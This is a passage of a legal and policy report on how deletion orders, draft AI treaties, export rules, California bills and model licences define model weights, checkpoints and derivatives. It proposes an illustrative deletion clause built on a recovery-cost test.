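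FTC officials justify the remedy as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profit from a wrong. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong. He also worries that a private plaintiff with a tiny claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

He proposes that a judge first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. If most of the value comes from that data, deletion is usually fair. If only a small share does, the judge should ask whether the company knew it was breaking the law, how the harm of keeping the model compares with the harm of destroying it, and who else depends on it. The judge should also consider milder remedies, such as output filters, further training, unlearning or a compulsory licence fee.

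For innocent mistakes, he compares the problem to a building that stands slightly over a neighbour's boundary. Courts usually award money and let the building stand if the builder didn't know, the intrusion is small, and removal would be very expensive.

Defenders of the remedy see its severity as an advantage. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote with two colleagues that it should show companies that illicit data collection is "not worth it". Large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, and to set a fine, a regulator must first put a price on the harm, which is especially hard for privacy. A fine also leaves the model in use. The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the effect that deleted data still has on a model an "algorithmic shadow", through which the model can reveal facts about people or make guesses about them.

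Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. He thinks the FTC's cases so far were plausibly proportionate, because companies such as Everalbum had built specialised models largely from the data in question. He objects to the possible future use of the same wording against a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet.

Old checkpoints could make the remedy less drastic than he suggests. A checkpoint saved before the model processed the unlawful data falls outside the formula, so the company could retrain from it without that data. If the data had entered only during Olmo 3 Think's post-training, Ai2 could have kept the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and repeated only the post-training, at about 16% of the full cost. If the data were a single blog post in a shuffled pretraining run, it would appear halfway through on average, and the company would have to repeat about half the run.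 If unlawful documents were scattered throughout the run, the only clean checkpoint would be near the start. In each case, the company would need to have kept the right checkpoint and a record of when it used which data.

Proportionality is a reason to spare a model or choose a milder remedy, but not to spare some of the model's files once a judge has decided that the model must be destroyed. Exempting optimizer files would undo that decision without making the penalty fairer to the company.

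### Whether any court has ordered a model deleted

Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest the FTC's order, and the FTC obtained the later orders through settlements. No court therefore had to decide whether the remedy was lawful or how much it could cover. Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion, and none seems to have done so since.

Two US copyright cases over AI training came close to the question of what must be destroyed, but the courts did not have to answer it. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a former rival in legal research (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The dispute was over whether Ross could lawfully train on Thomson Reuters' material, and Ross had already shut down. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors settled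 for at least $1.5 billion over pirated books. According to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, the settlement requires Anthropic to delete the pirated datasets. It does not require Anthropic to delete any model, and the judge had already held that training on books could be fair use.

The New York Times has made the largest pending demand, asking a federal court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, treats the demand as a test of whether the remedy belongs in copyright law.

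The US Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which" such copies can be reproduced, including printing plates. The second power may be more useful against a model, because a plaintiff would need to show only that the weights can produce a copy of a work, not that they are one. Since the Act says that a court "may" order destruction, judges apply the usual test for an injunction, which considers the harm to each side, whether money would be an adequate remedy, and the public interest.

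### Whether the weights are a copy of the training data

For the first power, and for copyright law in other countries, it matters whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers within eight days of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court held that the models contained the lyrics, and that memorising them was a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges recognised that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still held OpenAI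 responsible for preventing further infringement. OpenAI appealed, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still listed the appeal as open in August 2026.

In London, Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The High Court accepted that an intangible file can be an "article", but *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes its finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Stability's copying of the photographs during training did not make the model an infringing copy. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

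The Munich court went further in July 2026, when GEMA won a second case, against the music generator Suno. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) forbids Suno to reproduce five musical works and the refrain of a sixth by storing "parameters or other data structures" in a model in Germany. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, though Suno can appeal the judgment. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that the judges compared storing music in a model's probabilities to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. By that reasoning, a quantized copy should also count if it can still reproduce the songs.

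The phrase "parameters or other data structures" probably covers more kinds of file than any other wording in these cases. It would include an optimizer file or an adapter, whether or not either counts as a model. But the judgment concerns only six works and does not order Suno to destroy anything. Suno could comply by removing the songs from the model, or perhaps by moving the weights from its German servers to another country. A future claimant could also ask for destruction, since German copyright law gives owners a right to have unlawful copies destroyed.

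Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model would contain a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The same weights could then be a copy of one song and not of another. This would help explain the two European results, because GEMA had obtained recognisable lyrics with simple prompts, while the London judge found no stored images. Lemley and Cooper think this is the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying one. (Lemley formerly represented AI companies in several of these disputes.) The approach also leaves open how easy extraction must be. GEMA's staff entered the same prompt 176 times to get their example of one Suno song, and only four times for another.

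A functional test of this kind would classify files badly for a pledge about a whole model. Jack Morris's retrained version of gpt-oss-20b could reproduce passages from some books. If OpenAI's release would not readily produce the same passages, only the retrained file would count as a copy of those books, even though the two files are separated by only a few hundred chip-hours of training. A crude 2-bit copy might be too damaged to reproduce any passages but still save its holder most of the cost of training the model again.

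## How treaties, export rules, statutes and licences define weights and derivatives

The FTC identifies models by the data used to build them. Most laws and draft treaties on advanced AI instead use the number of arithmetic operations in training, which a government can estimate before training starts and which roughly tracks how capable a model will be. The drafters were mostly deciding who needs a licence, an inspection or a safety plan, and their definitions are often wrong for deciding which files to delete.

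### Draft treaties that leave existing weights alone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building an AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and bans some kinds of research. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on the same danger, gives similar powers to a new international agency.

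*Article II* from If Anyone Builds It defines training carefully but barely defines weights, and Scher and colleagues use the same wording. The article describes parameters only in parentheses, as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights and biases. It defines a training run as any computation that optimizes parameters with gradients or another search method. Post-training includes any training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect.

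No article in either text orders anyone to delete weights, and neither text defines a copy, a checkpoint or a derivative. The main limits apply to new training:

| Training run | Rule in both drafts |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developer reports it first, and the authorities may refuse or pause it |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions |
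| Post-training over 10²³ operations | Banned |

By mid-2025, Scher and colleagues estimate, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. Many of these are public, so they think it infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to stop anyone from changing them much. That is a sensible approach to public models. The drafts also apply it to secret ones, although a developer could delete those. (One of the four authors is Barnett, who doubts that anyone could verify the deletion.)

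The limits still allow a holder to do a good deal with old files. Jack Morris's partial reversal of gpt-oss-20b's post-training took 768 chip-hours. Even at the full speed of an H100, a common AI chip, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, which nobody would have to report. A developer could also finish an old checkpoint if little of the training was left. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so with the authorities' approval, the post-training limit would allow roughly the last 3 per cent of such a run. Averaging checkpoints or rounding a model to 4 bits takes far fewer operations. The simplest of these methods don't optimize anything, so they may not count as training.

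Some articles affect existing weights in other ways. Under Article IV, a developer doing a monitored run must hand over checkpoints on request, including the final model. A company that had pledged never to transfer that model would have to break its pledge. In Scher and colleagues' version, the copy might also go to the United States and China. Article X requires the coalition's technical body to give them all information relevant to compliance, but Article XIII denies countries access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. It is unclear from the draft whether a checkpoint counts as information.

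Under Article XV, a country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and help show that it will be unable to deploy dangerous systems, or any system above the treaty's limits. It does this by giving up or disabling its chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Weights might be such an asset, but the only example in the text is chip-making equipment. A cluster counts only if it is more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold the largest open models, which Barnett puts at about 1 TB. A departing country could therefore keep its weights and a small machine to run them on, though it couldn't serve millions of users.

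The drafts are much stricter about chips. Under Article V, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the authorities certify its destruction. A deletion pledge could usefully apply the same rule to files, presuming that a missing backup still exists until the developer shows what happened to it.

### The US rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the list of items that need an export licence, under classification number 4E091. The entry covers the "parameters" of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and defines parameters as "any value learned during training".

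This wording covers the master weights, whatever the file is called, and the numbers in an adapter, because both are learned values. A lawyer could argue that it covers even the optimizer's running averages. The bureau's explanation of how the rule applies to models made abroad lists quantization as a form of further training that leaves a model under control, so a 4-bit copy would still be controlled. Coverage is less certain for a file of differences between two models, because a program calculates the differences by subtraction after training.

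The rule also shows how to count operations. In a simple layer with N weights, one training example takes 2N operations to produce an output, since each weight needs a multiplication and an addition. Working out the gradients takes another 4N. For D examples:

operations = 6 × N × D

If Ai2 trained the Olmo example on 10 trillion tokens, using 8.36 billion weights for each, training would have taken about 5 × 10²³ operations. This is about 1/200 of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered the model.

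The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, and in some cases the training of a different model. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²⁴ operations, and 30 per cent of them use text generated by a secret model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Because the share is above 10 per cent, the company must add the operations used to generate the text and to train the secret model. This brings the small model's total above 2 × 10²⁶, so it needs a licence. The total would have stayed at 10²⁴ if the share had been 9 per cent. Different checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of the secret model count as one source, so the company can't get under 10 per cent by dividing the work among them.

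This definition uses arithmetic to establish lineage, and it covers distilled models that contain none of the original weights. But it counts only text that the company has not published, so the company could avoid the rule by publishing the text before training on it.

Published weights were exempt. A model made from published weights was also exempt, unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule gives the first limit as 2 × 10²⁵.) Unpublished models were exempt if they had used less training than was needed to match the best published one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal an unpublished model weaker than one they could download.

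The rule required a licence to send weights out of the United States, move them between foreign countries, or pass them to a new user within one. A company that copied its own model from Virginia to Frankfurt was exporting it. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could use an exception if they met security conditions. Answering a foreign customer's questions over the internet did not count as a transfer, even if the customer was not allowed to hold the model's weights. A handover between two American companies inside the United States did not count either, but the bureau warned cloud providers to be careful when training a model for the American subsidiary of certain foreign firms, because the parent might receive the weights.

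Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. The rule exempted such disclosures to employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries. Many AI laboratories would otherwise have needed licences for their own staff.

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it, so the definition was never tested in practice. The bureau promised a replacement, but its later rules have dealt with chips, and no new control on weights seems to have appeared by late 2026.

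### California's two bills and the EU's one-third line

California came closer to a rule for removing models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and completely before they started to train it. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" as any of these:

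- an unmodified copy
- a copy changed after training by something other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

The second item would include a quantized or pruned copy. A variant with more fine-tuning than the third item allows could become a separate covered model, with its own developer responsible for it.

A full shutdown had to include derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. Open-source developers had objected that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers, so the bill's author narrowed the duty. The bill defined shutdown as ceasing to operate the model, so a developer could have complied by stopping its servers without deleting any files. Keeping the files makes sense in an emergency, when the developer may want to study what went wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September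 2024, partly because it selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that pretrained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, even if it called the two stages separate projects. SB 53 defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine the output. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but they don't have to list or delete their copies.

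The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it under the EU's AI Act. If the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, the company counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties limited to the modification. If the company doesn't know how much computation the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For the most advanced models, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations. When the original developer continues training its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model.

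### When a compute line decides what to delete

Lawmakers use a compute threshold to decide who should bear a duty. A company that adds a third as much training as the original developer has greatly influenced the result, so it is fair to ask that company to document the result. Whether a deletion pledge should cover a file depends instead on how much of the original model remains in it, and further training usually leaves most of the model there.

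Suppose a pledge to delete Olmo 3 Think used the one-third threshold to exempt "new models". The original cost about $2.75 million. A partner could spend a little over $900,000 on further training, call the result new and keep a model at least as good as the deleted one. The extra training would not hide the model's origin, since Zhu and colleagues' test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after a similar share of extra training.

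A compute threshold can also exempt files that have had too little training. The export rule covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but a checkpoint saved 80 per cent of the way through had used only 0.96 × 10²⁶, which was below the threshold. The developer could have exported that checkpoint without a licence, and the recipient could have finished the training with at most a fifth of the total computation. This gap would be serious in a deletion pledge. It mattered less for the export rule, which was meant to control the few most capable models and was accompanied by restrictions on the chips needed to finish training them.

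Both problems are worse because an inspector needs the developer's training logs to tell which side of the line an unlabelled checkpoint is on.

The exemption for models weaker than the best published one creates a different difficulty, because the threshold changes whenever someone publishes a better model. A model that a developer must delete in March might be exempt by June because a rival has released a stronger one. This may be acceptable in a treaty about dangerous capabilities, since the capability is then available to everyone, but a rival's release is irrelevant to a court that wants a company to give up what it gained by breaking the law.

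### A licence that names checkpoints and optimizer states

The OpenRAIL licences, which let people use a published model but forbid certain harmful uses, have some of the most complete wording. Stability AI and its partners released the first Stable Diffusion models under one of these licences in 2022. That licence's definition of the model expressly includes checkpoints and optimizer states, which the orders and statutes leave out.

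The definition of derivatives is broader still. It covers modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model made by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output of the Model" in order to make the other model perform similarly. The licence lists distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. Without the purpose condition, the definition might cover any model whose training data included a few Stable Diffusion images from the web. But purpose is hard to prove, and a developer could say that it used the old model's outputs only to improve variety.

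The table compares the wordings for a secret model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations:

| File | Export rule | SB 1047 | OpenRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint after 80% of the operations | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Optimizer file with master weights | Yes | Probably, as a copy | Yes |
| Adapter without its base | Probably | Unclear | Probably, as a modification |
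| Difference between the model and a variant | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, as a modification |
| Small model distilled from it | Yes, above the 10% share | No | Yes, if meant to perform similarly |

OpenRAIL also counts offering the model as an online service as distribution, which the export rule did not. This suits a licence meant to make every user accept the same restrictions. But a company that used this definition in a pledge not to transfer its weights would have to stop selling access to the model.

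Lawyers doubt that such licences are enforceable. In the United States, weights may have no copyright owner, because copyright protects what a human author creates and an automated process sets the weights. A licence would then be only a contract, which binds those who agreed to it, and someone who got the model from a third party may not have agreed. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are probably unenforceable for similar reasons. No court seems to have settled whether weights are protected. These doubts concern the licences' legal basis, not their wording. A court order or a treaty would bind its parties whether or not anyone owned a copyright in the weights.

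### Chemical weapons, smallpox and cattle plague

Governments have for decades regulated other dangerous things that people can split into parts or reproduce. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, the munitions designed to release them, and the equipment designed for using those munitions, "together or separately". An empty shell designed for nerve gas is therefore a chemical weapon even if the gas is in another country.

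The convention also covers weapons whose ingredients are harmless until mixed. In the 1980s the United States made an artillery shell that held two liquids, which mixed in flight to form the nerve agent sarin. One was mostly isopropyl alcohol, which pharmacies sell as a disinfectant. The convention singles out the "key component", the ingredient that does most to make the product toxic and reacts quickly with the others, so pharmacies can still sell the alcohol. The same approach would work for an adapter built on a public base model, with the pledge covering the adapter but not the base.

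Two features of the Chemical Weapons Convention don't carry over to model weights. The first is its quantity limit. The convention permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes, so a factory that needs ten tonnes but holds a thousand would have to justify the excess. A similar limit does little for weights, because a developer can make a thousand copies from one in an afternoon. The second is verified destruction. Inspectors can watch workers burn a known number of tonnes of chemicals, but watching a developer erase one disk doesn't show whether copies remain on others. The last declared chemical stockpile was gone by July 2023, and Scher and colleagues point out that members also declared 97 former production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

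The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep live smallpox virus. No other institution may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome at any time, and the organization forbids attempts to assemble the whole genome from fragments. The genome has about 186,000 letters, so another laboratory can hold about 37,000, which is plenty for developing a diagnostic test.

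A 20 per cent limit would fail badly for model files. Kim's compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B is 15 per cent of the original's size and solves as many programming tasks. Counting weights instead of bytes would catch that copy, since it still has a value for nearly every weight in the language model. But five companies could each hold a different fifth of the weights and combine them in an hour. Five laboratories could divide the smallpox genome in the same way, but they would have to build a working virus from the pieces, which takes rare skills but is possible. In 2017 Canadian researchers made horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments they had ordered by post.

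The closest match to a pledge about models concerns rinderpest, or cattle plague, which veterinarians had eradicated by 2011. Laboratories still had samples, so the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health asked countries to destroy them or move them to a few approved sites. They had to define "rinderpest virus-containing material", and their definition lists laboratory strains, "valid and expired vaccine stocks", tissue from infected or suspect animals, engineered viruses that contain distinctive rinderpest sequences, and full-length copies of the genome, including DNA copies of its RNA.

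Several of these have counterparts among model files. Expired vaccine is like an old checkpoint that nobody uses, and a DNA copy of the genome is like the same weights in another format. The definition excludes genome fragments that can't become part of a virus capable of reproducing. It combines a list that a laboratory technician can check against a freezer's contents with a test of whether other material could bring the virus back.

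That test is easier to apply to a virus than to a model file. A fragment either can or can't become part of a reproducing virus, whereas recovery cost ranges from 0 to 1 and someone must choose a cutoff. The answer for a model file can also change quickly. A 2-bit copy that is nearly useless today may be worth keeping if someone publishes a better repair method next year.

A deeper difference is also that a developer that recorded the value of every weight before erasing a model would still have the model. Turning a genetic sequence back into a virus takes a specialised laboratory, so the Pirbright Institute in Britain still achieved something in 2019 when it destroyed its last large stocks of rinderpest after recording the genetic sequences of its samples.

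## A definition that covers every sufficient copy, tested case by case

Like the rinderpest definition, the US legal definition of a machine gun combines named items with a functional test. The text on GovInfo, the US government's document service, covers any weapon that someone can readily restore to automatic fire, and names one part, the frame or receiver. It also covers any combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person possesses or controls them. A pledge about an AI model needs the same elements, plus some exceptions and a date.

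### An illustrative clause for deletion

The following clause is an illustration, not existing law. The Holder is the party making the pledge, and the Model is the AI model it has promised to delete.

1. The Holder shall destroy every copy of the following, whole or partial, at any precision, in any format, encrypted or not: (a) the Model's weights; (b) every checkpoint from the training that produced the Model, and every optimizer file that contains weights; (c) every model that anyone made for the Holder by changing, merging or extending the weights in (a) or (b), including reward and value models.
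2. The Holder shall also destroy any other file made from the Model or its training from which someone could restore, assemble or reproduce the Model's performance at a recovery cost below 0.25.
3. In applying paragraph 2, the Holder shall count together all files and keys that it holds, that anyone acting with it holds, or that the public can obtain. If a set of them meets the test, the Holder shall destroy enough of the set that the rest does not. Adapters, weight differences and decryption keys fall under this paragraph only.
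4. The Holder may keep: (a) an optimizer's running averages, stored without weights; (b) one checkpoint with a recovery cost above 0.9, for removing personal data from other models; (c) any model that was public before the counting date; (d) hashes, fingerprints and logs needed for verification; (e) the Model's ordinary outputs, models trained only on those outputs, training data and code.
5. The counting date is the day the Holder announces the pledge. The duty covers every copy that exists on that day or that anyone makes from one later. The Holder shall destroy live copies within 30 days and scheduled backups by the date in the annex. Destroying every copy of the key counts as destroying an encrypted file.
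6. If the Holder later finds a covered file, it shall lock the file at once, report its location and everyone who had access within seven days, and destroy it within 30. A prompt report is not a breach if the Holder had searched with reasonable care.

Paragraph 2 uses three verbs because "restore" alone may be too narrow. In an opinion published by Justia, a US court considered a pistol and a kit for converting it into a carbine. It reasoned that to restore something is to return it to an earlier condition, so nobody can "restore" a rifle from parts that were never combined. A holder could likewise argue that assembling a model from layers saved on different dates does not "restore" it, because those layers were never combined before.

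The machine-gun definition counts only what one person possesses or controls. Companies that split a model's decryption key among themselves could argue that it covered none of them, so paragraph 3 also counts what others hold if they act together.

Paragraph 1(b) goes back to the start of pretraining, so a company that wants to keep an unpublished predecessor of the Model would have to negotiate an exception that names it. The other party could then ask how much it would cost to recreate the Model from that predecessor.

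The 0.25 threshold is a choice, set slightly above the rough estimates for the most damaged copies, those at 2 bits or with half the experts missing. Most other files have a recovery cost near 0 or near 1, and half-trained checkpoints, which fall in between, are already on the list, so fewer files are close enough to the threshold to dispute. The EU's one-third threshold for companies that modify other people's models is also far from most cases, since most fine-tuning will not reach it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

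If the duty covered only the copies the Holder had at the deadline, the Holder could spend the 30 days passing copies to a friendly company. The duty therefore covers the copies it had on the day of the announcement. The last sentence of paragraph 6 addresses another risk. An engineer who finds a forgotten backup two years later might quietly delete it, because mentioning it could put the Holder in breach. The other party would then never learn who had access to the backup.

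### A version for non-transfer

The non-transfer clause has to take account of what each recipient already has:

1. The Holder shall not give another person, or let another person copy, any file named in paragraph 1 of the deletion clause.
2. Nor shall it provide any other file that would let the recipient restore, assemble or reproduce the Model at a recovery cost below 0.25. This test counts what the recipient and its affiliates already have, what the public can obtain, and everything the Holder has sent them before.
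3. Before sending an adapter, weight difference, key or partial copy, the Holder shall obtain a written statement of which related files the recipient and its affiliates hold.
4. Answering requests over a network is not a transfer, unless the answers contain weights. Moving a file between the Holder's own sites is not a transfer if the site is on the list in the annex.

Suppose a company has licensed a secret base model to a contractor. It has also fine-tuned the base model to find flaws in software, and has pledged not to transfer that version. An engineer then sends the contractor the adapter for the fine-tuned version. The contractor already has the base model, so it can get the fine-tuned version running within minutes. A pledge that covered only "complete model weights" would allow this. Paragraph 2 forbids it, and the engineer should have known that from paragraph 3.

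If the contractor got the base from somebody else only after the company sent the adapter, the company would not have broken paragraph 2 by sending it. The company's contract should therefore require the contractor to delete the adapter before accepting the base and to report receiving it.

### Four wordings and twelve files

The table applies four wordings to files left over from a secret model that a developer trained from scratch and has promised to delete:

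- "The weights" is the plain phrase, with no definition.
- The lineage definition covers the training data and any information or work product that originated from it, in whole or in part, as in the Cambridge Analytica order.
- The list alone names model weights, checkpoints, optimizer states, fine-tuned variants and adapters.
- The drafted clause is the deletion version above.

| File | "The weights" | Lineage definition | List alone | Drafted clause |
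|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer file with master weights | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer's moments alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late checkpoint | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit copy | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Adapter | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Only if its base is still available |
| Fine-tuned variant | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
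| Reward model made from the model | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| One shard of eight | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Encrypted backup | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes, unless every key is gone |
| Distilled model | No | Probably | No | No |
| Training data with code | No | Data yes, code unclear | No | No |

The plain phrase clearly covers only the 16-bit file. It doesn't specify a date, precision or format, so a holder can read it as meaning only the final weights in the form used to run the model. Legal definitions of a model offer little help. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and regulatory documents and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. It proposes that a neural-network model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. This definition would settle whether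 a chatbot's input filter is part of the model, but not whether an old checkpoint is the same model.

Companies can exploit such gaps. When regulators argued that Clearview AI's face-recognition system violated privacy rights, the company replied that its algorithm was separate from its database of face embeddings. A developer could similarly argue that its optimizer file is separate from its weights.

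The lineage definition covers almost everything in the table, but also much that the table leaves out. A developer's next model, trained from scratch on the same web pages, originated from the same data, as did every saved answer and test report. Wilf-Townsend notes that "work product" could include things other than machine-learning models, although orders have focused on models in practice. This breadth may be right when the data itself was unlawful, but if the aim is to delete one model, the definition would also require the developer to delete that model's successors.

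The list covers the optimizer's moments because it includes optimizer states, but the drafted clause exempts them. The moments contain no weights and would probably save almost nothing in rebuilding the model. The list omits the reward model, which may keep nearly every layer of the deleted model under a different name. A court might call the reward model a fine-tuned variant, but an engineer searching for the listed words would miss it.

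The list names whole, readable things, so it does not clearly cover a shard or an encrypted backup. The drafted clause covers both with the words "whole or partial" and "encrypted or not". One shard of eight may have a recovery cost close to 1, so the clause is stricter here than a pure recovery test would be. This does not burden the developer, which has no use for an eighth of a deleted model, and it means nobody has to find out who has the other seven shards.

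The list covers every adapter, but the drafted clause stops covering an adapter for a secret base once the base and its variants are gone. If the deleted model were a variant of a public base, the clause would still cover the adapter, because the developer could download the base again. The last two rows involve a larger disagreement about whether a definition of a model should cover other ways of recovering its abilities.

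### Who measures recovery cost, and how

Nuclear inspectors already use a test of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stops accounting for and inspecting nuclear material in waste once the material is "practicably irrecoverable", a phrase that also appears in a US regulation, the NRC's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018). In a paper on how to apply it, Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, call defining the phrase in a technically justified, objective and verifiable way a significant challenge. They compare the effort of extracting material from each type of waste with the effort of extracting uranium from ore:

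highest permitted concentration = constant × amount needed for a weapon × relative effort

Ore has a relative effort of 100, and its limit is set at 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne. Waste set in cement takes twice as much effort to unpack, but unpacking is only 5 per cent of the work, so the relative effort is 105 and the limit for natural uranium is 1,050 grams per tonne. For uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which is far more useful for a weapon, the formula uses about 28 kilograms instead of 10 tonnes, which lowers the limit to 3 grams per tonne.

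The result is a table that a plant operator can consult before discarding anything. Its figures still rest on expert judgement, which Hogue and colleagues admit is somewhat subjective, but experts debate them once, in a meeting, rather than at every plant. Parties to a pledge could similarly pay for one careful study of each type of damaged or partial copy, then publish the findings in an annex.

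Experts advising the IAEA in 2016 recommended that recovering plutonium or enriched uranium from waste should take ten times the effort of producing it from ore. Recovery cost cannot include a margin like that because it never exceeds 1. The closest equivalent would be to cover every file that saves its holder anything, which may suit a treaty about a catastrophic model but would be excessive for most court orders.

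The holder of a model file could measure recovery cost most accurately, since it has the code, the data and the best settings. But it has a reason to want a high figure, and could get one by not trying hard to repair the file. The measurement should therefore assume the cheapest known method, as Hogue and colleagues do when several processes could recover the same material.

A holder could also understate the compute used in the original training. If training took 10²⁶ operations and repairing a damaged copy takes 2 × 10²⁵, the ratio of repair to training compute is 0.2 and the clause covers the copy. If the holder reports only 7 × 10²⁵ operations for training, the ratio rises to 0.29 and the copy is exempt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules have no independent technical mechanism for checking such reports. An annex to the European Commission's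 AI Act guidelines (2025) gives two methods of estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. If an inspector asked for both estimates, a dishonest holder would at least have to falsify two sets of records consistently.

A successful test of a file restores the model that the holder promised to delete. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running parts of a developer's declared work in a mutually trusted data centre, one that all sides believe is secure enough not to leak. The parties could run the test in such a centre and then destroy the restored model, but no such centre seems to exist yet. It would be safer to test damaged copies of a smaller model and assume that the larger one is at least as easy to repair. The experiments with low-bit copies support that assumption.

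Whether the pledge covers a file can depend on the choice of tasks. The version of Kimi K2.5 with half its experts removed lost less than two points on general tests but far more on hard science questions. If the parties count a score within two points of the original as a full recovery, this version needs no further work to recover on the general tests but does need some on the science questions. The pledge should name the tasks in advance and cover a file if it passes the test on any important group of them. The parties to a treaty on biological weapons would choose different tasks from a court that wants a company to give up a commercial product.

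### When training gets cheaper

Better algorithms lower the cost of starting again, but they may not help an old file, which is tied to an old architecture. Suppose training the model cost 100 units and a damaged copy needs 10 units of repair. If the cost of matching the model from nothing falls to a third each year, the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, the ratio changes like this:

| Years after the pledge | Cost from nothing | Cost of repair | Recovery cost |
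|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 33 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 0.90 |

The file becomes exempt within a year although nobody has touched it, so a holder might delay its search in the hope of an exemption. Fixing only the denominator at 100 would not help, because after about 15 months, starting from nothing would cost less than 25 units, and even a worthless file would meet the test. It is better to fix both figures by adding a sentence to paragraph 2 that requires recovery cost to be measured with the methods and prices of the counting date.

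A new repair method could later make a lawfully kept file valuable. A court can probably ignore this, since the company gave up what it had gained at the time. A treaty could require members to list the files they keep under the exemption and retest them each year.

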